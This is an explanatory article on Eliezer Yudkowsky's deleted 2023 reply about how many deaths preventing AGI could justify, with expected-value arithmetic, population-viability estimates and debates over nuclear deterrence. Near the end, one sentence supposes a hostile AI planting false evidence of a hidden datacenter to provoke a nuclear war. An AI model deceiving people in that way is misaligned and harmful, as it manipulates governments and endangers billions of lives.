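# Yudkowsky's 2023 reply on how many deaths preventing AGI could justify

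## The TIME article, the question and the deleted reply

Around 1 April 2023, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered a question on Twitter (now X) about how many deaths the world should accept to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He gave no number, but said that enough people would have to survive to keep the species going, with food to live on. He later deleted the post. Critics have quoted it as evidence that he would let billions of people die. The reply is hard to follow without the article he had published in TIME magazine three days earlier, which touched on nuclear war.

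Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the Wikipedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he is best known for popularizing ideas about "friendly" artificial intelligence, roughly AI with goals that are good for people. By 2023 he had lost most of his hope that he would see such AI. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He and Nate Soares made that case in a 2025 bestseller, in which they argued for a global ban on advanced AI. In September 2026 they and Duncan Sabien marked the book's anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

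### The TIME article

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about two weeks earlier. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the politician Andrew Yang signed the letter.

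Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. On 29 March he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME. He granted that the pause would be better than none, but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried about AI smarter than people, which he thought a lab could build without noticing. The most likely result of building it, he wrote, was "that literally everyone on Earth will die." He guessed that making such a system safe could take thirty years or more, and thought a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again.

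So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to all large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), with no exception for governments or militaries. He said he might exempt AI trained only on biology problems, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train these models) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and keep lowering the cap as training algorithms became more efficient.

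Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium enforced even against countries that had not signed it. If intelligence reports showed such a country building a GPU cluster, he wanted the other countries to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In a follow-up two days later, he conceded that applying the ban to non-signatories was extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the states that join them. The nearest precedent he offered was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He also said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

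The passage that caused most of the trouble concerns nuclear exchange, a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted governments to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks "above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. The second claim is stronger, because a person can believe extinction is worse than nuclear war without favoring any particular act, whereas willingness to run a risk is a policy. Yudkowsky did not write how large a risk he had in mind, or how many deaths he would accept if it led to war.

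The article quickly drew attention, and a reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing. Hostile readers, including Pessimists Archive in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted in 1968 that population growth would doom humanity. Others took the nuclear passage as a call to use nuclear weapons, a reading Yudkowsky rejected in writing on 31 March. People on Twitter also began asking him hypothetical questions. He habitually answered these, even when the trap was obvious, and once joked that dodging an absurd hypothetical would cost him his magic powers.

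### The question and the reply

Two people preserved the exchange. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent about a decade promoting longtermism (the view that shaping the far future should be a leading moral priority) and now attacks it, quoted it later in 2023 in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. A LessWrong commenter also preserved it, in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), a post about why people in policy debates hear "this outcome is worse than that one" as a call to bring about the lesser evil.

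Torres quotes the question as "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" The commenter's version has the same wording, but before it come a remark that Yudkowsky had "gestured at nuclear risk" and an ellipsis. It is unknown what the ellipsis replaced. The remark ties the question to the TIME article. The asker wanted to know the size of the loss, which Yudkowsky had not specified there, and "allowed to die" meant, at least in part, allowed to die in a war over the ban. Torres supplies the same context in the surrounding paragraphs, but the commenter's version shows that the asker had it in mind too.

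Yudkowsky answered in two sentences totaling forty-two words. He began by asking for "enough survivors on Earth in close contact to form a viable reproductive population", meaning a group large and connected enough to keep reproducing over generations without dying out from inbreeding or bad luck. Close contact matters because many people scattered in groups that never meet could fare worse than a few towns within reach of one another. He added "with room to spare", so the biological minimum would not have satisfied him, but he did not specify what he took that minimum to be or how much room he wanted.

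The survivors also "should have a sustainable food supply", which rules out a population that is large when the fighting stops but starves over the next few winters. The condition suits a nuclear war especially well, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. That connection is a guess from the context, because Yudkowsky named no particular catastrophe in the reply.

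He gave the reason for these conditions in his second sentence. As long as they are met, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." He seems to have meant that the survivors could rebuild and eventually settle space, which extinction would make impossible. He did not say how likely this was.

Yudkowsky did not write in the forty-two words that any number of deaths short of that point would be acceptable. Readers infer it, which is understandable, because he was asked for a maximum number of deaths and answered with a minimum number of survivors. Torres subtracted that minimum from the world's population and got more than eight billion people.

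On a weaker reading, Yudkowsky was marking the point past which humanity could never recover, and leaving open what people may do to each other before that point. His reply, at 42 words, is too short to settle which he meant. The question used the word "allowed", and he answered without objecting to it, which somewhat supports the stronger reading. But he never used the word himself, and the fact that he talked about what would remain possible afterwards also lends some support to the weaker reading. The phrase "any number", which some readers may want to hold him to, is a paraphrase.

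### What survives of the exchange

Because the post was deleted, its wording is known only from two quotations. They match on all forty-two words, down to the commas, which rarely happens when people quote from memory, so the wording is very probably right. The quotations may not be independent, though, because both writers could have copied the same screenshot, or one could have copied the other. Both wrote as critics, but the commenter was careful enough to add that there was no evidence of Yudkowsky advocating a nuclear first strike, which someone trying to make the reply look worse would be unlikely to volunteer. No screenshot, archived copy or third quotation has turned up to check the two against.

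Neither Truthdig, which refers only to "someone", nor the commenter names the person who asked the question. It is therefore unclear whether it came from a worried ally, a curious stranger or an opponent looking for a quotation. It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky added anything later in the thread, such as a qualification.

Torres is the only source for the date, and places the question three days after the TIME article, which would be 1 April 2023, allowing for time zones. That was April Fools' Day, but neither Torres nor the commenter treated the reply as a joke, and it is consistent with what Yudkowsky had just published under his own name. If the date is right, he was asked the question after he had denied, on 31 March, that he was proposing nuclear strikes. It is not known whether the asker had read the denial.

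The commenter is the only source for the deletion; Torres does not mention it. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky deleted the post because he worried that some people would read it as advocating a nuclear first strike, meaning the use of nuclear weapons before an opponent uses them. This is plausible, since he had been defending himself against much the same charge the day before. But the account is second-hand, and no statement of the reason in Yudkowsky's own words has surfaced.

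There is also no record of when he deleted it. If he did so within the hour, he probably saw the problem himself, while a deletion weeks later would look more like a response to criticism. In either case, he could have worried about being misread without changing his mind. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky withdrew the wording, but nothing in that account suggests that he changed his view.

Two other posts by Yudkowsky might clear up some of this. X encodes the time of posting in each post's status number, and these two, 1642216007552106496 and 1642234887011971072, were posted at 17:23 and 18:38 UTC on 1 April, the day Torres's account points to. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the TIME article linked to the earlier post, called it "the final addendum", and complained that the copy had left it out. So it was probably a clarification of the article, and at least that reader thought it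 important enough to include with the text.

Birdwatch Archive (2023) collects the fact-checking notes that users propose for one another's posts. In one note, from the morning of 2 April, an anonymous user cited Yudkowsky's later post to support the statement that he "does not call for nuclear strikes." The user was objecting to somebody else's post, which had gone up about 38 minutes after Yudkowsky's. The note writer is not a very reliable source, because the note describes the TIME article as an argument about research by Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Facebook, and the article mentions neither. The archive also lists the note as still needing more ratings before X would show it to ordinary users.

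The text of both posts is missing. One of them may contain Yudkowsky's explanation for deleting the reply, in which case the commenter's account would no longer be the only one. Or both may be further clarifications of the TIME article, written before anyone had asked him how many people could die.

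## The reasoning behind the answer, with numbers

In the reply, Yudkowsky stated a condition and a hope but gave no argument connecting them. A reader can reconstruct the argument in four steps with the help of the TIME article. First, AGI built with present methods would kill everyone. Second, humanity can still recover from a catastrophe that leaves enough survivors. Third, extinction is permanent, so everyone alive would die and no later generations would be born. Fourth, any loss short of extinction is therefore the lesser one, however many people die.

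This would explain why Yudkowsky answered a question about deaths by describing survivors. On this reasoning, the number of dead matters much less than whether the survivors could start again.

### Parfit's comparison

The last step goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is larger. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, in which billions die. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater", because humanity could still have a long history after the 99% war. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted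 a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) quoted the passage and estimated how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length could still be lived, more than a million for each person alive today. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

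Bostrom also gave a reason for the second step. He thought one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. But he classed a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe too, comparable in seriousness to extinction, so to avoid one the survivors would have to rebuild as well as go on having children.

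Parfit was right about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The study used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then judged whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Some read only the question. Others first read either a reminder that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, or a description of a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after losing 80%. The researchers repeated the test with other groups. The table gives the share who chose the gap between the second and third outcomes.

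| Group | Bare question | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People whose top cause is existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

Two further versions for the British public replaced the human victims with zebras (44%) or had the catastrophe make people sterile without killing them (47%). Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term unless something draws their attention to it.

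The last group in the table has only 65 people across both columns, and the researchers recruited it partly through an effective altruism newsletter. Even so, the gap between its answers and the public's helps explain why the reply shocked people, since Yudkowsky answered as that group would and most of his readers would not. It is less clear that a reminder would have won those readers over. Participants who read about the very good future also read that humanity recovers, whereas Yudkowsky offered only a chance of recovery. And a catastrophe that kills 80% of people leaves about 1.6 billion alive, far more than the reply seems to require.

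Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found a similar reluctance. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority. Among Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. A short course in multiplying likelihoods by stakes did not change how highly American participants prioritized preventing extinction.

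### How few people are enough

In Truthdig, Torres put the smallest viable population at 150 people, or 40,000 on more conservative estimates. Subtracting 40,000 from a world population of 8.054 billion gave 8,053,960,000 deaths. Torres repeated the range of 150 to 40,000 in a journal article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025).

Both ends of the range match studies of starship crews. The anthropologist John Moore simulated families aboard a multigenerational ship and arrived at about 150 to 180 people. Marin and Beluffi, in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018), got down to 98 by managing who has children with whom, and called that a lower limit. The top end comes from Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). Smith thought a few hundred people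 far too few and recommended 14,000 to 44,000, with 40,000 as the safe choice, to keep a crew healthy for about 150 years and through at least one severe disaster. According to *World ships* (2020), he also wanted the number of people who arrived to be large enough to match a common human breeding population of about 10,000.

Conservation biologists use effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes, which is usually smaller than the headcount. Under a 1980 rule, which *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* applies to otters, a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Some biologists would double both numbers. According to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, long-term thresholds once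 ranged from 500 to 5,000 and have settled between 500 and 1,000. An effective size in that range probably requires a few thousand people, which is well inside Torres's range.

The range is reasonable, but it applies only loosely to a ruined Earth. Survivors of a war would not have passed a health screening or agreed to a breeding plan, so more of them would be needed. They would also have a planet to spread over, while a ship's crew has to stay small. Yudkowsky also asked for "room to spare", which Torres did not add. These differences would barely change the death toll, since even 40,000 people are only 0.0005% of the world's population.

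A nuclear war would probably leave far more people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, thought it unlikely to cause extinction directly. They reported one estimate of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Most of the victims would starve because soot would ruin harvests for years. For the larger war, the modelers assumed a world population of 6.7 billion. In their model, the bombs killed 360 million people, and about 5.3 billion more had no food by the end of the second year. That leaves roughly a billion survivors, about 25,000 times Torres's 40,000.

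A rival team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as divided, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists major uncertainties at every stage of the modeling. The eight billion deaths are therefore the most the reply might permit, and nobody has offered them as a forecast.

### The arithmetic

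Let N be the number of people alive, 8.054 billion, and p the chance that AGI kills all of them if nobody prevents it. Let D be the number of deaths that prevention costs. Suppose for now that only people already alive count. Without prevention, the expected number of deaths (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) is p times N. Prevention is the better choice if

D < pN

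which is the same as requiring more than (1 − p)N survivors.

| Chance that AGI kills everyone (p) | Most deaths prevention may cost | Fewest survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 805 million | 7.25 billion |
| 50% | 4.03 billion | 4.03 billion |
| 95% | 7.65 billion | 403 million |
| 99% | 7.97 billion | 81 million |
| 99.9995% | 8.05396 billion | 40,000 |

Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability above 95%, and that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. If only present lives count, a 95% probability justifies the losses only if about 400 million people survive, ten thousand times Torres's 40,000. Losses that leave only 40,000 survivors would be justified only if "above 95%" means almost exactly 100%. But the modelers' war between the United States and Russia kills about 85% of their world's population,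 so at 95% Yudkowsky could accept even the certainty of that war.

If prevention might cause a war but isn't certain to, D is the expected number of deaths. A one-in-ten chance of a war that kills 5 billion people counts as 500 million deaths, so prevention is better whenever p is above about 6%.

Now add the future. Let F be the number of people who could live later, and s the chance that the survivors recover well enough for those people to exist. Prevention costs D lives and, with probability 1 − s, the future too. Going ahead with AGI costs both the present population and the future, with probability p. Prevention is better if

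D + (1 − s)F < p(N + F)

When F is as large as Bostrom's 10^16, eight billion deaths shift the balance by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The terms with D and N hardly matter, and the condition shrinks to

p > 1 − s

In words, the deaths are justified only if AGI is more likely to kill everyone than the survivors are to fail to recover. The death toll matters only through its effect on s, the chance of recovery, and the reply's conditions about contact, numbers and food all affect that chance. Yudkowsky wrote that there would be "still a chance", which is enough for someone as pessimistic as he is. If p, the chance that AGI kills everyone, is 95%, the chance of recovery only has to exceed 5%. If p is 10%, recovery has to be more than 90% likely, and it is hard to be that confident that 40,000 people could recover in the ruins of an industrial civilization.

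F does not have to be astronomical for prevention to be better. If p = 95%, with a 50% chance of recovery and only 40,000 survivors, prevention is better when the future holds more than about 900 million people. If p = 10%, with a 95% chance of recovery, the future has to hold more than about 145 billion people, or eighteen times the present population.

Anyone who defends the reply, read as saying that 40,000 survivors are enough, must therefore either put the chance of avoiding doom below about five in a million or give considerable weight to people who do not yet exist. Yudkowsky's remark about "reaching the stars" suggests the second.

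Both formulas favor prevention because they leave out the benefits of AGI if it goes well and the chance that someone builds it later anyway.

### Objections to the premises

In the LessWrong thread that preserved the reply, commenters argued over how sure a person has to be that AGI would kill everyone before preferring nuclear devastation. The commenter who had quoted the reply granted that devastation is preferable if AGI is certain to kill everyone, but thought nobody had justified that certainty. Another answered that the choice is between two risks, so neither outcome has to be certain. The first commenter replied that Yudkowsky had accepted actual devastation, not just a risk of it.

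The arithmetic supports each of them under different assumptions. If the devastation is certain and nearly total, and only present lives count, p has to be almost 1. If the devastation is only possible, or future people count, a much lower p can be enough. Someone still has to estimate p, and experts' estimates differ widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad.

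I think the more damaging objection is that the survivors might build AGI themselves.

If the survivors rebuild and face a chance q of dying from AGI, prevention improves the odds of a vast future only if s(1 − q) > 1 − p. When q equals p, no chance of recovery is high enough, because the war only postpones the same danger and adds the risk of never recovering. Prevention therefore makes sense only if the danger is lower the second time. With p at 95% and a 50% chance of recovery, q has to be below 90%. With p at 10% and a 95% chance of recovery, q has to be below about 5%.

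Yudkowsky could answer that safety research needs more time, since he guessed in TIME that it might take thirty years or more. This argument supports a peaceful ban better than a war that devastates the world, because few people would be doing such research afterward. The survivors might or might not remember why the war happened and keep the ban.

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad raises the related problem that the future is probably short if the risk of extinction stays high century after century. In his simplest model, a 20% risk per century makes the expected future worth only four times as much as one century, while a 0.1% risk makes it worth nearly a thousand times as much. At around 10 billion lives per century, four centuries hold 40 billion people, well short of the 145 billion in the example above. To keep F vast, a pessimist has to believe that the danger is high now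 but will soon fall to a very low level, a claim Thorstad thinks is poorly supported. At p = 95% this matters less, because a much smaller future is enough.

The assumption that AGI brings no benefits is also open to dispute. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure aging and disease. At that rate, almost 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year delay, though even a very capable AI would not prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive now, he compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to about 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill them. On these figures, even a permanent ban that causes no war deaths gives them a higher life expectancy than an immediate launch only if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone (p) is above 97%.

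The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, and in his model a delay is often better than an immediate launch when the initial risk is high. His paper therefore counts most against defenses of the reply that don't appeal to future people.

Others doubt that AGI would end the future. If AI systems replaced people and built a flourishing civilization, much of F might survive. Torres notes that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, so by his definition humanity might not be extinct even if AI killed every human. Suppose such successors would realize a share v of the future's value. The condition for a vast future becomes p(1 − v) > 1 − s. At p = 95% and v = one half, the survivors' chance of recovery has to exceed 52.5%, rather than 5%. If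 v is 1, the future's value doesn't affect the comparison when the survivors are sure to recover, and otherwise it counts against prevention.

Nobody knows what v is. Such systems might have no experiences, or might pursue goals worthless by any human standard. Bostrom warned that a successor species might lack the qualities people have reason to value.

Other critics accept the numbers but deny that they settle what anyone may do. Truthdig retells an example by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which a lunatic in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and a US president considers killing everyone in the country to stop him. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the expected loss from the lunatic's plan is 10 billion lives, and the attack would seem justified because it would kill far fewer people. If only present lives count, the expected loss is about 8,000, far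 fewer than the attack would kill, so the attack is monstrous even by this arithmetic. Häggström offered the case as a reason not to let such calculations guide policy.

Torres rejects F, holding with some qualifications that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. That leaves only the count of present lives. Contractualists judge an act by whether the people it affects could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They may object even when the count favors prevention, because a person about to die in a war can reasonably reject a principle that trades lives for a better total.

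Bostrom allows for such objections. He called his rule, to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are other moral ends. A defender of the reply can also restate the first formula using each person's chance of surviving instead of totals. If the deaths from prevention fell at random, each person's chance would be the number of survivors divided by N, and prevention would be in everyone's interest whenever that chance was higher than 1 − p. But a nuclear war would not kill at random. People in the targeted cities, and in northern countries where the harvests failed, would be much less likely to survive than people in Australia or New Zealand, and they could reasonably reject prevention on those terms.

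## Whether the reply endorsed nuclear war

A person can accept all of this arithmetic and still refuse to start a war over it. Whether Yudkowsky endorsed nuclear war therefore depends on whether he was only ranking mass death as less bad than extinction, backing a policy that accepts some risk of nuclear war, or calling on governments to start one.

The reply's wording supports the ranking. Yudkowsky points to the chance that survivors would still have, which answers the question only if he thinks AGI would leave no such chance.

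The reply is weaker evidence that he supported risking nuclear war to enforce a ban on AGI. Given the question, he was probably thinking of deaths that the ban itself might cause, but he didn't mention a ban, a war or a risk. The TIME article is better evidence, because in it he explicitly asked nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

The reply was not a call to start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky named no country, weapon or target, and people can be allowed to die in a war that someone else starts. The LessWrong commenter who quoted the reply conceded that it was not such a call, and Torres acknowledged in Truthdig that Yudkowsky opposes nuclear first strikes.

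### The explanation of 31 March 2023

Yudkowsky had already explained the nuclear passage in his follow-up to the TIME article. If a country outside the agreement was building a datacenter that might kill everyone, he wanted the allied countries to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country threatened to retaliate with its nuclear weapons. The risk he meant was that it would carry out the threat. He did not want the allies to use nuclear weapons first, and wrote that the taboo against doing so "continues to make sense to me."

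He also wanted the allies to announce well in advance what would make them strike, and used Russia as an example. Suppose Russia promises nuclear retaliation for any conventional attack, expects the allies to back down, and builds a large GPU farm. The allies believe the farm could kill everyone, so they bomb it anyway, and Russia retaliates. Neither side wanted this war, and Russia might never have built the farm if it had known the allies would bomb it. Yudkowsky added that the allies should be just as explicit even if they were wrong about the danger, because each side's beliefs and actions would cause the war.

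The Russian example goes much further than the article's "some risk". For the example, Yudkowsky assumed that Russian retaliation was "a true and certain fact", and thought that Britain, the United States and China would still not consider it in their interest to let the farm go ahead. He was describing what the three governments would conclude if they came to see large training runs as he does, but it is hard to see how he could hold that view without reaching the same conclusion.

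Announcing red lines also prevents only wars that start from a misunderstanding. A government that understood the threat might still build the datacenter because it thought the AI was safe or worth a war, and Yudkowsky's policy would then require the strike.

If Torres has the date right, Yudkowsky gave this explanation a day before the reply, so he can't have been explaining the reply itself. The explanation is still evidence against reading the reply as a call for a first strike, since he would have had to abandon overnight a position he had just set out at length. It doesn't show how many deaths he thought preventing AGI could justify, because he did not discuss that on 31 March.

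### The 2026 essay

In April 2026 Yudkowsky restated the position in an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. By then he wanted the expensive chips used to grow and run large AIs kept in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. He imagined North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored datacenter. He thought diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy it. Yudkowsky doubted that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them", but he did not think the possibility was a reason to leave the datacenter alone.

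The North Korean case is easier than the Russian one because North Korea has far fewer weapons and Yudkowsky expected it not to use them, whereas in 2023 he had assumed retaliation was certain. The example therefore gives little idea of how large a war he would accept.

He defended the taboo on first use more firmly than before, calling it one of the great triumphs since the Second World War. He accused some of his opponents of inventing a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters", and wrote that a conventional missile "will do quite well." He also defended having been so blunt in TIME, which had given him one day to write the piece. In 2023 he had claimed that both world wars started because countries were unclear about what would make them fight. Now he offered narrower examples. On one historical view, Hitler took polite British warnings about Poland as conciliatory, and Saddam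 Hussein is thought to have misread diplomats similarly before invading Kuwait in 1990.

Yudkowsky does not mention the reply in the essay. He comes closest when explaining why nobody should be eager to throw away limits such as the first-use taboo. There he says life on Earth has to go on "in the sense of 'life goes on'", and not merely in the sense of superintelligence not killing everyone. This is in tension with the reply, where he asked for much less, but a person can want ordinary life to continue and still think a ruined world is better than an empty one. No later statement by Yudkowsky about the reply is known, though one may exist.

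### Making a threat and preferring the outcome

In the discussion below *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, the LessWrong commenter said a fair reading of the reply was that Yudkowsky "would trade nuclear devastation for preventing AGI". This criticism does not depend on a first strike. Governments accept small risks of nuclear war fairly often. Another participant pointed out that every shipment of aid to Ukraine carries one, if Vladimir Putin's threats are to be believed. Accepting the devastation itself is much worse, and Yudkowsky was describing a world in which the deaths had already happened.

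One participant answered that nuclear powers already make this trade through deterrence. Retaliation can't stop missiles that are already in the air. It would kill more people and make a nuclear winter more likely, so a government that cared only about the number of survivors wouldn't retaliate. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate anyway, because the threat makes an attack less likely. The participant thought deterrence was hardly less insane than Yudkowsky's view, and that both made some sense in context.

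The other side replied that committing to an action to make a threat credible is different from "just outright preferring X over Y." A president can promise retaliation while dreading it, and might even secretly intend not to retaliate, but Yudkowsky seemed to be stating a preference. The defender of deterrence then asked how anyone could believe a threat from a person who admitted to preferring the other outcome. The other side answered that this was irrelevant because governments would be making the threat, and Yudkowsky did not seem to be holding back his real views.

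The rejoinder describes the reply correctly, since Yudkowsky was not threatening anyone in it or writing to a government that might build a datacenter. It is less convincing as an objection to the policy. Retaliation achieves little once deterrence has failed, but Yudkowsky thinks bombing the datacenter would still save whoever survives the war. The allies would therefore have a reason to carry out the strike, so the preference that shocks people also makes the threat more credible. Someone with that preference can still hope above all that nobody builds the datacenter.

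Torres asks in Truthdig why it matters that the first strike is conventional if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than eight billion people. It matters a great deal if retaliation is unlikely, because an airstrike would then probably kill the people in and around one building, while a nuclear attack would kill far more. If retaliation is certain, as in the Russian example, the distinction matters much less. The allies would not break the taboo on using nuclear weapons themselves, but they would knowingly choose an act that would lead to a nuclear war.

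Torres again wrote in terms of risk two years later, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting, in their 2025 book, to stop superintelligence even by military action "that risks killing billions of people in a thermonuclear war." This is a critic's paraphrase, but it is close to the policy Yudkowsky defends.

### Whether the threat would work

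Other critics attacked the policy in the TIME article without mentioning the reply. The headline of VICE's news story, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, comes close to the ranking but replaces extinction by AI with the development of AI. Unlike most readers, Yudkowsky considers the two nearly equivalent. The story is less accurate than its headline. VICE reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", which he had not written.

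VICE also made a better argument, that an American airstrike on a Chinese datacenter, or a Chinese one on a datacenter in Texas, "would start a war, full stop." The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon and was unlikely to tolerate bombing. If VICE is right, "some risk" is a serious understatement. But its examples involve the two countries that Yudkowsky most wanted in the agreement, and his plan would be in trouble long before any airstrike if either stayed out.

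A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, argued that the policy was a mistake even for people with that worry. The writer allowed that it might make sense for someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, but asked everyone else to suppose that China's president, Xi Jinping, threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's datacenters unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The writer put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. The government would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably hide its datacenters and speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defense. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war, and AI would be no safer.

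Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty, comparable to those on nuclear and biological weapons, and not an ultimatum from one country. The writer had anticipated this and thought that a nuclear power that refused to sign would be in the same position as the United States in the example. But the two cases seem different, because a coalition that has shut down its own large training runs is asking the holdout to give up something it has already given up itself, and the holdout has less reason to suspect a grab for advantage. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone asked supporters of the plan whether they would accept the bombing of an American datacenter if the United States were the holdout. One American said yes, even if many people died. Another supporter compared it to attacking a laboratory that was building a lethal virus after diplomacy had failed, though the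 American government might not see it that way.

The Effective Altruism Forum writer also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could spend trillions on safety research, and could punish a holdout by cutting off its trade, internet access or chips. In the writer's view, the danger from AI would also be lower in such a world, so less harm would be justified in preventing it. A hostile AI might also exploit the policy by spreading false evidence of a hidden datacenter in Russia and letting the resulting war destroy its opponents.

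These arguments concern different numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nuclear power defies the ban, and a 20% chance that it answers an airstrike with nuclear weapons. The policy then carries a 2% chance of nuclear war. If such a war kills 5 billion people, that is 100 million expected deaths. VICE in effect raises the 20% to almost 100%, and the expected deaths to about 500 million. The Effective Altruism Forum writer doubts that the ban would work. If it lowers the chance that AGI kills everyone from p to r, then, counting only people alive now, it is worth having roughly when

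D < (p − r)N

with D and N as before. At 100 million deaths, the ban has to lower the danger by more than about 1.2 percentage points. At 500 million, it has to lower it by about 6.2. For someone who starts from 95%, a moderately effective ban easily passes either test. But if threats only drive the datacenters underground, r is no lower than p, and no number of deaths is worth it. Yudkowsky gave no estimates of this kind in the article, the follow-up or the 2026 essay.

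### Saying it in public

Some of the dispute is about how people interpret such statements. On 1 April 2023, apparently the same day as the reply, Ngo published *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, which uses two terms from Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can ask listeners to judge a claim apart from what it might imply. Under contextualizing norms, listeners expect the speaker to address the implications, and regard silence about them as sloppy or evasive. LessWrong has strong decoupling norms, and so do philosophers who compare outcomes. Among them, someone can claim that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder without anyone suspecting a plan to kill old people, but in a policy debate some people will suspect one.

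Ngo thought this was partly reasonable, because decoupling lets people spread stereotypes by reciting true but unrepresentative facts, or steer a debate with loaded hypotheticals and then insist that they were "just asking questions." He also listed reasons someone might not endorse a war even if they thought it less bad than the alternative. They might have a moral rule against starting wars, or fear that endorsing one war makes others more likely. They might hold power only because others trusted them not to use it that way. When many people disagree about the facts or have different values, starting the war alone can also resemble defection in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting for itself but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

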